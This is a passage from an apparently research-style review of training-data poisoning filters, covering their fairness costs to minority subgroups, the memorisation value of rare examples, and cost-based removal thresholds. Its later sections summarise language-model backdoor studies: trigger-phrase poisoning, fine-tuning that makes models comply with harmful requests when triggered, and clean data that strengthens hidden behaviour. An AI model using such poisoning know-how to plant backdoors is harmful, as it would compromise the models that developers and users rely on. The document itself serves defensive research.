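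The amplification problem also arises in federated learning. *Can Private Machine Learning Be Fair?* contrasts robust rules, which discard unusual clients, with fair rules, which give more weight to clients with less common data. *FUSE* (2026) examines a fair method that multiplies each client's update by a power of its loss, so that clients for which the model performs poorly count for more. An honest client with a high loss then sends a large update, but so might an attacker seeking more influence. The server cannot tell them apart by size alone, so *FUSE* also compares the updates with directions learned from a small set of trusted, labelled examples.

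### A privacy filter that deleted whole subgroups

Some of the clearest recent counts of removals by subgroup come from a privacy filter that Modi, Balaji and colleagues (2026) designed in *Revisiting the Provable-Auditable Privacy Gap of DP-SGD*. The filter deletes training examples that a model is likely to memorise. Like a poison filter, it scores individual examples and removes the highest scorers in each class.

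Researchers tested a poison filter on ColoredMNIST, which has one class of even digits and one of odd digits. Most even digits are red and most odd digits are blue, so blue even digits and red odd digits are the minorities. The researchers varied the size of these minorities and measured how much of each group the filter removed.

| Minority share of each class | Blue even digits removed | Red odd digits removed | Majority digits removed |
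|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 100% | 100% | 1.1–1.2% |
| 5% | 27.6% | 21.4% | 0.3–0.6% |
| 10% | 12.2% | 8.6% | 0.5–0.8% |
| 25% | 4.3% | 3.2% | 0.8–1.1% |

Modi and colleagues conclude that the effect becomes milder as the minority grows. Removal rates do fall, but much of the fall occurs because the filter in effect had a fixed removal quota. The figures imply that it deleted about 1.7% of the even digits in every version. A minority that makes up 0.5% of the class is less than a third the size of this quota, so it can disappear completely. A minority of 5% can lose at most about a third of its members, and the blue even digits lost 27.6%, close to that limit.

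Blue digits made up about 83% of the even digits the filter deleted when they were 5% of that class, and about 64% when they were 25% of it. The filter deleted them disproportionately in both cases, but each deletion removed a smaller share of the group when the group was larger.

Some of this may be unavoidable for a privacy filter. In the version with 25% minorities, the researchers trained unfiltered models with and without one extra image, and measured how easily they could tell from the finished model whether the image had been included. They estimated the privacy loss at 1.145 for a minority image and 0.043 for a majority image. A filter designed to remove memorised examples will therefore tend to remove minorities. Poison filters aren't designed to do this, but those that flag isolated examples may remove similar ones.

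### Records of people

The evidence from tabular data is more mixed. In *Automated Data Cleaning Can Hurt Fairness in Machine Learning-based Decision Making*, Guha, Khan and colleagues studied five datasets about income, credit and heart disease. They compared men with women, white people with everyone else, and people over 30 with younger people, treating the first group in each pair as privileged.

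Two of the three outlier detectors tested flag extreme values in a single column, such as a value more than three standard deviations from the average. The third, an isolation forest, flags records that are unusual as a whole, which makes it the most similar to a poison filter. None of the detectors consistently flagged the disadvantaged group more often. Which group was flagged more often varied between datasets, and sometimes between detectors on the same dataset.

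Cleanlab, a separate tool that detects probable label errors, flagged the privileged group more often in four of the six comparisons that showed a significant difference. Without verified labels, Guha and colleagues could not tell which flagged records were actually mislabeled.

These results are compatible with those for Waterbirds and CelebA, where the groups made up about 1% of the photographs. Women or people under 30 can be a large part of a dataset, and a large group may be unlikely to look like an outlier even if it is disadvantaged. The results might differ for a very small demographic group in tabular data, and the study did not examine combinations such as race and sex.

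Guha and colleagues then corrected the flagged records and trained models on the corrected data. They measured fairness in two ways, by comparing the two groups' recall (the share of people with a good outcome whom the model correctly identifies) and their precision (the share of positive predictions that are right). The table shows how often the correction made a significant difference.

| Correction | Fairness worse | No significant change | Fairness better |
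|---|---|---|---|
| Outliers | 19.6% | 72.2% | 8.2% |
| Predicted label errors | 33.3% | 42.9% | 23.8% |

Correcting outliers made fairness worse more than twice as often as it improved it. The evidence is weaker for label errors, where the split was 14 configurations to 10. Correcting labels improved overall accuracy in 90.5% of configurations and never reduced it, so accuracy was a poor guide to fairness here too.

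The effect of cleaning on fairness depended on the fairness measure. Across all types of correction, including filling in missing values, equality of recall got worse in 32.7% of configurations and better in 7.5%, while equality of precision got better in 16.9% and worse in 11%. For 38 of the 40 combinations of dataset, group, error type and measure, at least one cleaning method did not reduce fairness.

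The researchers corrected the data by replacing outlying values with the column's average or most common value and flipping labels that looked wrong. A poison filter would have deleted the whole record, so the fairness results apply to filters only by analogy. The flagging results are more directly relevant because both procedures flag records.

One older experiment did remove suspected poison from tabular data. In *Data Cleaning for Accurate, Fair, and Robust Models*, Tae, Roh and colleagues (2019) poisoned an income dataset and a credit dataset, then removed anomalies with k-means clustering. They measured fairness as the ratio between two groups' rates of positive predictions, where 1 means equal rates. Filtering raised the ratio from 0.048 to 0.095 for men and women in the income data, and from 0.650 to 0.764 for older and younger people in the credit data. Accuracy also rose, by seven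 points on the income data and four on the credit data.

Filtering can therefore make a poisoned model slightly fairer, perhaps because the poison had made it less fair. But the first ratio was still extremely unequal after filtering. Tae and colleagues also do not report how many clean records the filter removed from each group.

### Missing measurements for common filters

Few if any studies of spectral signatures or activation clustering, including those from 2025 and 2026, report what share of each demographic group the filter removes. The best direct evidence about a poison filter is still Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues' work on EPIC, which they first presented at a workshop in 2023.

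The choice of test data helps explain the gap. *SoK* (2025), a review of 183 backdoor defences, found that researchers had evaluated over 73% of them on MNIST or CIFAR-10. Those datasets contain digits, animals and vehicles and don't record sex, race or age, so experimenters have no demographic groups to count.

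## What the discarded examples were worth

Deleting a clean example does almost no harm if the remaining data can teach the model the same thing. But if the example was the only one of its kind, the model may stop recognising that kind altogether. The number of clean examples a filter deletes therefore does not show how much the model lost.

### Why rare examples can matter

Large neural networks usually fit nearly all their training data, including unusual examples and wrong labels. Feldman (2019) argues in *Does Learning Require Memorization?* that this can be necessary for good accuracy on new data.

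Feldman treats each class as a mixture of subgroups with very unequal frequencies. Pictures of birds, for example, cover many species, photographed close up, in foliage or against the sky. In a dataset of n examples, some subgroups will appear only once. Learning that one example noticeably helps with similar inputs if the subgroup makes up about 1/n of all inputs, but brings almost no benefit if the subgroup is far rarer. A single example is not enough to distinguish these cases, so a model has to memorise examples of both kinds to get the benefit from the more common subgroups.

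Feldman's main theorem puts a price on failing to do so. Call an example a singleton if it is the only one from its subgroup, and let α be a subgroup's frequency. Then

expected error ≥ lowest achievable error + τ₁ × (expected number of singletons that the model gets wrong)

where

τ₁ = E[α²(1 − α)ⁿ⁻¹] / E[α(1 − α)ⁿ⁻¹]

The chance that a subgroup with frequency α appears exactly once in n training examples is proportional to α(1 − α)ⁿ⁻¹, so τ₁ is the average frequency of the subgroups that appear exactly once. Feldman gives an example with 50,000 training examples and 50,000 subgroups, where the i-th most common subgroup has a frequency proportional to 1/i. About 17% of the training examples are singletons, meaning the only example from their subgroup, and τ₁ is about 0.47/n. A model that fits none of the singletons loses about 7 percentage points of accuracy in a ten-class task.

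The theorem is about models that fail to fit singletons, not filters that delete them. But deleting a singleton has the same effect if the model can't work out its label from the rest of the data, because the model cannot fit an example it never sees.

The same reasoning limits some defences that delete nothing. Khaddaj and colleagues discuss a defence whose predictions provably stay the same when an attacker changes up to a fixed number of training examples. To keep competitive accuracy, it can guarantee this only for a limited number of examples. A guarantee that no 50 training images can change a prediction also prevents 50 genuine photographs of a rare dog breed from changing it.

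### Memorisation and influence scores

Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, tested the theory with two scores. Both compare models trained with a particular example to models trained without it:

- The memorisation score is the increase in the probability that the model classifies that same example correctly.
- The influence score is the increase in the probability that the model classifies a given test example correctly.

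Suppose a dataset of 10,000 animal photographs includes one white peacock, and white peacocks make up one in 10,000 test images. A model always recognises white peacocks if it was trained on that photograph and always gets them wrong otherwise. The photograph then has a memorisation score of 1 and an influence of 1 on every test image of a white peacock. Deleting it reduces accuracy on white peacocks from 100% to zero, but lowers average accuracy by only 0.01 percentage points.

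If the dataset contains 1,000 such singletons, each from a different subgroup of the same frequency, deleting all of them lowers accuracy by 10 points. Deleting 1,000 of 5,000 photographs of ordinary peacocks might have no measurable effect.

Suppose a training set contains only two photographs of white peacocks. Each has a memorisation score of 0, because the model can learn from the other one. A filter that deletes both leaves the model with no white peacocks to learn from. Scores for single examples can therefore understate the harm from filters that delete similar examples together, as activation clustering does.

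Computing the scores exactly would take millions of training runs, so Feldman and Zhang estimated them by training 2,000 models on ImageNet and 4,000 each on MNIST and CIFAR-100, a relative of CIFAR-10 with 100 classes of 500 images. Each model used a random 70% of the data, so about 1,400 of the ImageNet models were trained on any given image and about 600 were not. Using random subsets also reduces the problem with pairs. Each white peacock would score about 0.3, because the other would be missing from 30% of the training sets.

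### Deleting memorised examples

About 32% of ImageNet's training images had a memorisation score of at least 0.3. When Feldman and Zhang deleted these images and retrained, accuracy fell by about 3.4 points, compared with 2.6 points when they deleted the same number at random. The difference is modest, perhaps because the high-scoring images included outliers and mislabelled images as well as unusual but useful ones.

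The effect was much more concentrated for high-influence images. Feldman and Zhang looked for pairs of training and test images from the same class in which the training image had a memorisation score of at least 0.25 and an influence of at least 0.15 on the test image.

| | MNIST | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs found | 35 | 1,015 | 1,641 |
| Test images involved | 33 (0.3%) | 888 (8.9%) | 1,462 (2.9%) |
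| Test images that depended on only one training image | 31 | 774 | 1,298 |

They then deleted the training images in the CIFAR-100 pairs, which were at most 2% of the dataset. Over 100 training runs with and without these images, average accuracy fell from 76.1% to 73.5%. Accuracy on the 888 test images in the pairs fell from 72.1% to 45.4%, which accounts for nearly all of the overall loss. Accuracy on the other 91% of the test set fell by about 0.2 points.

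Some of this loss is an artefact of how the dataset was built. CIFAR-100 has many near-duplicates and photographs from the same series, and these made up almost all the pairs with an influence above 0.4. But more than 80% of the influences were below 0.4, and most of those pairs showed similar objects photographed separately.

Feldman and Zhang also trained a network on all of CIFAR-100, kept its representations fixed, and retrained only the last layer on random subsets. Just 38 images then had a memorisation score above 0.25, compared with 18,099 when they retrained the whole network. The full network had already placed the unusual images close to the rest of their classes. A filter that uses representations from a fully trained model may therefore overlook many memorised images, which could be one reason why average accuracy often changed little after spectral filtering. EPIC scores examples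 while the model is still learning them, so it is less likely to overlook these images, which is consistent with its heavy losses in small subgroups.

### What later work changes

In *Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks*, Becker, Konrad and colleagues (2026) found that memorisation does not always help. They gave every training image an additional random label and added an output to the network to predict it. The output can succeed only if the network has kept information specific to individual images. They penalised the network whenever the output succeeded, which suppresses memorisation without deleting any data.

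The method raised test accuracy on ImageNet by 1.5 points to 68.5%. It lowered accuracy on CIFAR-100, and Becker and colleagues traced part of the drop to near-duplicates shared by the training and test sets. The method stopped helping when they trained on only a small part of ImageNet. They suggest that memorisation is useful when a dataset has too few examples of some kinds of image, and can be harmful when it has enough.

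Their experiment on an imbalanced version of ImageNet supports this. When memorisation was suppressed, the model failed to learn classes with fewer than 80 training images, while results for larger classes were mixed. This is indirect evidence about deletion, because the images were still in the dataset, but it agrees with Feldman's claim that rare examples are the ones a model needs to memorise.

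Becker and colleagues also question the memorisation score itself. It had almost no correlation (0.08) with how well the extra output predicted an image's random label. They argue that the score measures whether the model could classify an image without having seen it. That may make it a poor measure of memorisation, but it is useful for assessing a filter because it comes close to measuring whether the remaining data can replace the deleted image.

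*Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) suggests that memorised rare examples also help a model handle new combinations of rare features, so deleting them could do harm beyond their own subgroup. However, the survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) cautions that some of the theoretical results may not apply to typical datasets, and that memorisation can reduce accuracy when many labels are wrong.

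### Evidence from data pruning

Researchers also delete training data to save computation, which they call data pruning. Unlike poison filtering, pruning typically removes half or more of the dataset, and many pruning methods keep difficult examples and discard easy ones. It is still useful evidence because researchers have measured its effect on each class.

*DRoP* (Vysogorets, Ahuja and Kempe, 2024) compared several pruning methods and found that a method could have good average accuracy even though it removed whole classes. One method, Dynamic Uncertainty, keeps the images for which the model's predictions fluctuate most during training. It had arguably the best average accuracy with one type of network on CIFAR-100, but when it kept 10% of the data, it deleted some classes entirely. It tended to delete the most images from classes that were already difficult for the model.

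*RCAP* (Hassan, Khare and Paik, 2026) reports similar losses with newer methods. The table shows average accuracy across classes, then accuracy on the worst class, after two methods permanently deleted half the training data. TDDS scores images by how the model's behaviour on them changes during training. MetriQ, which Vysogorets and colleagues developed, also sets a separate quota for each class.

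| Dataset | All data | TDDS | MetriQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 77.9% / 55.0% | 71.9% / 43.7% | 69.5% / 54.0% |
| ImageNet | 84.5% / 20.7% | 78.8% / 0% | 71.8% / 0% |
| iNaturalist | 83.6% / 69.7% | 80.3% / 49.3% | 84.2% / 66.0% |
| CelebA | 92.0% / 90.1% | 91.5% / 87.4% | 93.1% / 91.7% |

On iNaturalist, TDDS lowered average accuracy by 3 points and worst-class accuracy by 20. The zeros on ImageNet mean that the model recognised no test images from at least one class, although average accuracy with TDDS was still almost 79%.

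Pruning did not always harm the worst class. On CelebA, MetriQ slightly improved performance on that class. Hassan and colleagues attribute such gains to deleting mostly from the majority class, which leaves the data more balanced. These results are for blond people as a single class, so they don't show what happened to blond men.

### Accidentally mislabelled examples

A picture of a plane that an annotator mislabelled "bird" and a poisoned example with a flipped label both get a high loss because the rest of the data supports a different label. The mislabelled picture will also tend to have a high memorisation score, since the model would not predict "bird" without having seen it, but what the model learns from it is wrong.

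Feldman's account suggests that learning a wrong label is harmful when the picture belongs to a subgroup with many correctly labelled examples, because the model can infer the right label from those. If the picture is the only example of its subgroup, the model has no other evidence, and trusting the label is the best policy as long as most labels are correct. Experiments by Becker and colleagues are consistent with the claim about larger subgroups. They gave 10% of ImageNet's training images wrong labels. When they suppressed memorisation, the model fitted fewer of the wrong labels, still fitted the correct ones well, and became more accurate on the test set.

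Deleting label errors should therefore help if the detector can find them. But correctly labelled images from tail classes can also have a high loss. Suppose that 10% of the labels are wrong in both a large class and a tail class. A detector deletes 80% of the errors in each, along with 2% of the correctly labelled images in the large class and 60% of those in the tail class.

| | Large class | Tail class |
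|---|---|---|
| Correct labels before | 900 | 45 |
| Wrong labels before | 100 | 5 |
| Correct labels after | 882 | 18 |
| Wrong labels after | 20 | 1 |
| Share of labels wrong after | 2.2% | 5.3% |

The share of wrong labels falls in both classes, so the cleaning appears to work. The large class loses almost nothing of value. But in the tail class, the filter discards 27 correctly labelled images to remove four errors, and the 18 that remain are probably the most typical.

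A method that discards high-loss examples could, in principle, lose a whole tail class. Ma and colleagues describe Co-teaching, which trains two networks at once, with each selecting low-loss examples for the other to learn from. They point out that such methods typically require knowing in advance what fraction of the labels is wrong. If that fraction is 20%, the method can reject a fifth of the data, which could include every example of a class that makes up 2% of it.

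Correcting labels instead of deleting images can go wrong in a similar way. Li, Ling and colleagues (2026), in *CARE*, used a version of CIFAR-100 in which the largest class was ten times the size of the smallest and half of the labels were wrong. They fine-tuned an existing image-and-text model on several versions of the labels:

| Labels | Share wrong | Accuracy, tail classes | Accuracy, all classes |
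|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 50% | 78.8% | 79.5% |
| Corrected without regard to class size, first setting | 24% | 78.2% | 79.6% |
| Corrected without regard to class size, second setting | 25% | 77.0% | 76.8% |
| Corrected with stricter rules for tail classes | 28% | 80.2% | 80.9% |
| True labels | 0% | 82.9% | 84.8% |

The second setting halved the share of wrong labels and still lowered accuracy by almost three points. The class-aware version left more wrong labels than the other two but gave the best accuracy. Li and colleagues attribute the difference to errors in the tail classes. Their training method gives those errors extra weight because it compensates for unequal class sizes.

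A single loss value doesn't distinguish a hard image from a mislabelled one. *Enhanced Sample Selection with Confidence Tracking* (2025) therefore looks at how the model's predictions change during training, and recovers correctly labelled images that a loss threshold would reject.

### When deletion helps a small group

Deleting correctly labelled data can also help a group that the model handles badly. Vysogorets and colleagues give an example with two equally common classes spread along a line. One is centred at −1 with a standard deviation of 0.5, and the other at 1 with a standard deviation of 1. The boundary with the best average accuracy misclassifies 4.8% of the first class and 12.1% of the second. If the defender randomly deletes half of the first class, the best boundary for the remaining data misclassifies 9.1% of each. The second class's error falls by three points, while the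 average error rises only from about 8.5% to 9.1%.

Jain, Hamidieh and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Subgroup Robustness via Data Selection*, choose individual examples to delete for this purpose. Their method, D3M, needs a validation set with group labels, but no group labels for the training data. It works as follows:

1. Estimate how much each training example raises or lowers the model's confidence in the correct answer for each validation example.
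2. Average these effects within each group.
3. Combine the group averages into one score per training example, giving more weight to groups with a higher loss.
4. Delete the training examples with negative scores and retrain.

A second version, AUTO-D3M, needs no group labels because it infers the groups from the estimated effects. The table shows worst-group accuracy. MultiNLI is a text dataset for classifying how one sentence relates to another.

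| Dataset | No deletion | D3M | AUTO-D3M |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA, age | 56.7% | 75.6% | 76.0% |
| CelebA, blond hair | 45.9% | 90.0% | 83.8% |
| Waterbirds | 57.9% | 87.2% | 81.0% |
| MultiNLI | 67.2% | 76.0% | 75.0% |

The CelebA age task had 50,000 training photographs, of which 40,000 showed young women or old men. Balancing the groups by random deletion would remove 30,000 photographs, and a model trained on equal groups reached a worst-group accuracy of 68.5%. D3M did better after deleting only about 10,000, though that is still a fifth of the data.

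These results don't suggest that an ordinary poison filter would help small groups. D3M deletes examples because of their estimated effect on groups the model handles badly, whereas a poison filter deletes them because they look unusual. Jain and colleagues also didn't test D3M on poisoned data.

Many of the deleted photographs came from recognisable categories, such as grey-haired people labelled "young" or people with stubble labelled "old". A large fraction of the examples in the worst categories were mislabelled. Jain and colleagues also deleted every example in the five worst categories, which raised worst-group accuracy from 56.7% to 68.4%.

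Deleting a whole category also removes its correctly labelled members, including people who really are young and grey-haired. The model may have become worse at judging their age, but the test could not show this because it compared only young and old men and women. The harm from a deletion depends on which examples are removed and how many similar ones remain, and researchers will see it only if the test measures performance on the people or things affected.

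## Setting the removal threshold

A filter ranks examples by suspicion, and the defender must decide how many of the most suspicious to delete. Decision theory gives a rule for choosing that number, but applying it requires several quantities that the defender rarely knows.

### The cost rule

Let π be the fraction of examples that are poisoned. Let f_P(s) describe how common a score s is among poisoned examples, and f_C(s) how common it is among clean ones. Let c_C be the harm from removing a clean example, and c_P the harm from keeping a poisoned one.

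Now take all the examples with the same score s. Deleting them costs (1 − π) × f_C(s) × c_C, because the defender loses the clean ones. Keeping them costs π × f_P(s) × c_P, because the poisoned ones stay. Deletion is cheaper if

f_P(s) / f_C(s) > ((1 − π) / π) × (c_C / c_P)

The defender should delete an example when its likelihood ratio, which is how many times as common its score is among poisoned examples as among clean ones, exceeds a threshold. That threshold is the number of clean examples for each poisoned one, multiplied by the harm of deleting a clean example relative to the harm of keeping a poisoned one. If 1% of the data is poisoned and both mistakes are equally harmful, the threshold is 99. At the same poisoning rate, if keeping a poisoned example is 99 times as harmful as deleting a clean one, the threshold falls to 1.

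Losing a clean example does the most harm when the remaining data cannot replace it. If losing a clean example from some subgroup is ten times as harmful as losing a typical one, the likelihood ratio needed to justify removal is also ten times as high. High scores may also be common among the subgroup's clean members, which lowers the likelihood ratio and is another reason to keep them. But the defender can make these adjustments only after identifying the subgroup, and an attacker who hides poison there raises π within it.

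### A million examples, 250 of them poisoned

Suppose a dataset has 1,000,000 examples, of which 250 are poisoned. A filter with a true positive rate of 95% and a false positive rate of 1% across all clean examples removes about 238 poisoned examples and 9,998 clean ones, so about 98% of the examples it removes are clean. For half of the removed examples to be poisoned, the false positive rate would have to be about 0.024%.

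Now suppose that 10,000 of the clean examples, or 1% of the dataset, belong to a subgroup with a false positive rate of 30%. The filter removes 3,000 examples from this subgroup, about 13 for every poisoned example it catches. It removes only 0.7% of the other clean examples.

Whether removing 9,998 clean examples is acceptable depends on how much harm that does compared with missing poisoned ones. Suppose the clean and poisoned scores follow two bell curves of equal width, with centres four standard deviations apart, which produces error rates close to those in the example. The table shows what the cost rule gives in this case.

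| Cost of one missed poisoned example, in lost clean examples | Likelihood ratio needed | Poisoned examples removed | Clean examples removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3,999 | 118 | 23 |
| 100 | 40 | 215 | 1,740 |
| 1,000 | 4 | 238 | 9,470 |
| 10,000 | 0.4 | 247 | 38,300 |

A defender who accepts a false positive rate of 1% here is acting as if missing one poisoned example were about as bad as losing 1,000 clean ones. Catching the next nine poisoned examples would mean removing more than 3,000 clean examples for each one caught. A defender who can't say how harmful each kind of error is can still work out the ratio that a proposed cut-off implies and judge whether it is believable.

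### What the defender has to guess

The attacker has good reason to hide π, the fraction of the data that is poisoned. Published experiments, which poison anywhere from 10% of the data to less than 0.001%, don't narrow it down much. This uncertainty matters because, when π is small, dividing it by ten multiplies the likelihood ratio needed for removal by about ten.

With a removal quota, the guess about π sets the number of deletions. Suppose 500 images in a dataset of 50,000 are poisoned, and the filter ranks all of them above every clean image. A defender who guesses 250 leaves 250 poisoned images in the dataset, while one who guesses 1,500 deletes all the poison along with the 1,000 highest-scoring clean images. Tran and colleagues set the quota at one and a half times the defender's upper bound on the number of poisoned examples, which guards against a low guess but also deletes clean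 data.

Koh and colleagues set their cut-offs to remove 5% of each class, while the attackers added poison equal to between 0.5% and 3% of the clean data. Even if a filter ranked every poisoned example as more suspicious than every clean one, at least 90% of the examples it removed would be clean at the lowest amount of poison, and at least 42% at the highest.

A filter that ranks examples poorly can miss poison even when its quota is generous. In the CIFAR-10 tests by Han and colleagues, Meta-Sift missed most of the poisoned images even though its quota of 1,000 was twice their number.

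Conformal calibration lets the defender set the threshold without guessing π, by fixing the share of clean data that the filter may remove. Whether that loss is worth accepting still depends on π and on how much harm each kind of error does.

The distribution of poisoned scores is also unknown, because the attacker can change it. Koh and colleagues designed attacks to evade five common filters. They put many poisoned points in the same few places, so that each had close neighbours and a nearest-neighbour filter would not flag it. They also kept the points within the allowed distance of their class average. Adding 3% poison raised a spam classifier's error rate from 3% to 24%, whichever of the five filters the defender used.

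If poison stays below the cut-off, the examples above it are mostly or entirely clean. A high score is then evidence against poisoning, and the cost rule no longer supports deleting the top of the ranking. The tests were demanding because the attacker knew the clean training data, the test data and the defender's training procedure. However, the models were simple linear classifiers, and one of the attacks barely affected a classifier of handwritten 1s and 7s. The tests still show that likelihood ratios estimated from old attacks may not hold for a new one.

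### When removing part of the poison is enough

The cost rule adds the same amount of harm for every missed poisoned example, but many attacks need a minimum amount of poison to work.

Suppose an attacker plants 500 poisoned examples and needs 200 of them to survive. The attack works if the filter removes half of them, leaving 250, but fails if it removes 65%, leaving 175. Raising the true positive rate (the share of poisoned examples removed) from 65% to 95% would not add protection against this attack and would probably remove more clean data. However, an attacker who expects a filter with a true positive rate of T can plant 200/(1 − T) examples, which is 4,000 if T is 95%.

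Han and colleagues report a possible case of partial removal on Tiny ImageNet. Their filter SAGE, which compares images with a few verified ones, caught an average of 126 of the 250 poisoned images, and the attack success rate fell from 30% to 10%. They conclude that the attack probably needs a large part of its poison to remain in the training set.

This result is weak evidence. In 20 trials, the attack succeeded six times without a filter and twice with it, and a gap that large would appear about a quarter of the time even if the filter had no effect. In the same test, the success rate rose to 50% after Meta-Sift removed 1,000 images, which also suggests a lot of random variation.

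The CIFAR-10 results make a better case. The table covers the bullseye polytope attack, with 500 poisoned images and 20 trials for each attack strength. A stronger attack changes the pixels more.

| Attack strength | Filter | Poison removed | Success without filter | Success with filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | Deep k-NN | 13% | 100% | 20% |
| Weak | Meta-Sift | 14% | 100% | 25% |
| Medium | Deep k-NN | 35% | 100% | 0% |
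| Medium | Meta-Sift | 17% | 100% | 35% |
| Strong | Deep k-NN | 44% | 95% | 10% |
| Strong | Meta-Sift | 21% | 95% | 40% |

On average, most of the poisoned images stayed in the dataset, yet the attack failed in most trials. Chance cannot explain drops this large. The defender was adapting an existing network, and Yang and colleagues found that about 90% of the poisoned images were necessary for the attack to work in that setting. If so, removing more than a tenth of them could be enough to break the attack.

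Results varied widely around the averages. At the two higher strengths, the number of poisoned images Deep k-NN removed had a standard deviation of more than 100, so it probably removed nearly all the poison in some trials and little in others. Meta-Sift also lowered average accuracy by two to three points, so the removal of poison may not be the only reason the attack weakened.

When the defender trains a network from scratch, only about 8% of the poisoned images (40 of 500) are effective. Yang and colleagues suggest that imitating the target is harder in this case because the attacker has to match the target's effect on the whole network instead of on one layer, and small pixel changes achieve this for only a few images. A filter that removed only those 40 images would stop the attack with a true positive rate of 8%, but removing the other 460 instead would give a rate of 92% and leave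 the attack intact. Retraining the model and testing the attack is therefore a better way to judge a filter than measuring its true positive rate.

### Minimum counts in language models

Attacks on language models also seem to need a minimum amount of poison, but the minimum does not grow with the dataset. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then gibberish, to teach the model to produce gibberish after the trigger.

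The backdoor worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, but not with 100. Although the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, the extra text did not dilute the attack. The 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text for a model with 13 billion parameters.

In these tests, an attacker who planted 250 documents would probably have failed if a filter had removed 60% of them, leaving 100. But an attacker can easily plant more. With 2,500 documents, the filter would have to remove 96% to leave 100, and the poison would still be only about 0.0016% of the text.

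A constant minimum number of poisoned documents makes the base-rate problem worse as datasets grow. If all documents were as long as the poisoned ones, the largest standard dataset would contain about 155 million. A filter with a false positive rate of 1% would delete about 1.5 million clean documents and at most 250 poisoned ones. For half of the documents it removes to be poisoned, a filter that catches 95% of the poisoned documents could delete only about one clean document in 650,000. For the smallest models, the limit is one in 30,000. Losing a typical document may matter less in a larger dataset, but a document that is the only one of its kind is just as hard to replace.

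Souly and colleagues found a similar pattern in fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model on a smaller dataset. They trained a model with 8 billion parameters to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present. The attack's success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples and changed little when the clean data increased from 1,000 to 100,000 examples.

The minimum number of poisoned examples needed for a backdoor depends on the attack and the model, so a defender cannot look it up. *SilentCall* (Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues, 2026) reports 161 fine-tuning runs in which no backdoor took hold with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, whatever their share of the data. Near that number, the outcome depended on the random seed. Souly and colleagues tested a simple behaviour, producing gibberish, and did not show that backdoors from the first stage of training would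 survive the later training that real models go through.

### When clean data strengthens the poison

Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) show in *Homeopathic Learning* that the same poisoned examples can be harmless in one dataset and effective in another. They told a small language model to answer only in German, then asked it to continue lists of numbers for a user named Michael. They kept only the replies that were plain lists of numbers, so the 5,000 poisoned examples contained no German.

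A fresh copy of the model trained only on these examples never answered in German. The researchers then added 100,000 clean lists that the ordinary model had written for other users. After training on the mixture, the model answered in German 72% of the time when a prompt mentioned Michael, and never when it did not.

An image classifier behaved similarly. The poisoned images were 500 handwritten digits from 0 to 4 with a white patch in the corner and the label "7". After training on them along with correctly labelled 5s, 6s, 8s and 9s, the classifier labelled 9.8% of patched 5s, 6s, 8s and 9s as 7. Adding 9,000 clean digits from 0 to 4 to the training data raised this rate to 60.5%. When the added digits were 5s, 6s, 8s and 9s instead, the rate was 6.2%, so the kind of clean data mattered and not just the amount.

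The likely explanation is contrast. In the number lists from Michael, the task and the name always occur together, so the model cannot tell which of them goes with the hidden behaviour. Clean lists for other users show that it isn't the task. Clarke and colleagues describe this with a simple formula:

L = 1 / (1 + c/n_P + c/(a + q × n_C))

Here L is the strength of the backdoor, from 0 to 1, and n_P and n_C are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples. The similarity q is 1 if the clean examples involve the same task as the poisoned ones and 0 if they are unrelated. The constants a and c represent how strongly training resists linking the behaviour to the task and to the trigger, respectively.

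With the values that they use for illustration (a = 50 and c = 1,500), 5,000 poisoned examples alone give a strength of 0.03. Adding 100,000 clean examples of the same task raises it to 0.76. The formula can also show what a filter would do to this mixture:

| Change to the mixture | Backdoor strength |
|---|---|
| None | 0.76 |
| Remove 10% of the clean examples | 0.76 |
| Remove 50% of the poisoned examples | 0.62 |
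| Remove 90% of the poisoned examples | 0.25 |

Under this formula, removing some of the poisoned examples weakens the backdoor gradually, and wrongly deleting clean examples does not weaken it. The experiments suggest a sharper threshold, because with 100,000 clean examples the model began to learn the backdoor once there were about 500 poisoned ones. A filter would have to remove more than 90% of the 5,000 poisoned examples to get below that. Clarke and colleagues did not test any filters, and their language models were small and only fine-tuned.

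Their findings may be consistent with those of Souly and colleagues, who saw little effect from extra clean data. The fine-tuning data in that study always included as many harmful requests without the trigger as with it, and each request without the trigger was followed by a refusal. More clean data may have changed little because the data already contained this contrast.

For the cost rule, this means that the harm from a missed poisoned example depends on the rest of the dataset. A defender can't estimate that harm by training a model on the suspicious examples alone, because they may have no effect unless they are combined with clean data of the same kind.

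### A measured trade-off on Waterbirds

Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues provide the clearest measurement of how much a stricter cut-off harms a small group. They combined EPIC with Just Train Twice, which repeats misclassified examples. They used EPIC to flag suspected poison and kept the flagged images out of the repeated set, but did not delete them, so each still appeared once in the training data.

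EPIC flags more images the longer it runs, so the epoch at which it stops works like a removal threshold. Across three stopping epochs tested on Waterbirds, with the white-square backdoor in 1% of the data, stopping later lowered both the attack success rate and worst-group accuracy.

| Images kept out of the repeated set | Worst-group accuracy | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 78.0% | 20.4% |
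| Those flagged by EPIC, at the setting that stopped the attack | More than 35 points lower | Below 1% |
| Exactly the poisoned ones | 81.4% | 0.5% |

An ideal filter would therefore have stopped the attack and kept worst-group accuracy above 80%. EPIC lowered worst-group accuracy by at least 1.7 points for each point it cut from the attack's success rate. Average accuracy stayed above 80% in every version, so it reflected little of this loss.

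At the setting that stopped the attack, EPIC combined with Just Train Twice had a worst-group accuracy of at most about 46%. EPIC had flagged so many of the water birds on land that Just Train Twice had few left to repeat. EPIC alone had reached 55.8% against the same attack, with an attack success rate of 0.1%. The two experiments used different training settings, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that a defender who needed to stop the attack would have done better with EPIC alone.

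These results cover one attack on one small dataset, with three stopping points. A filter that better separated poison from minority examples would have a less severe trade-off, and the gap between EPIC and the ideal filter shows how much improvement is possible.

### What an evaluation should report

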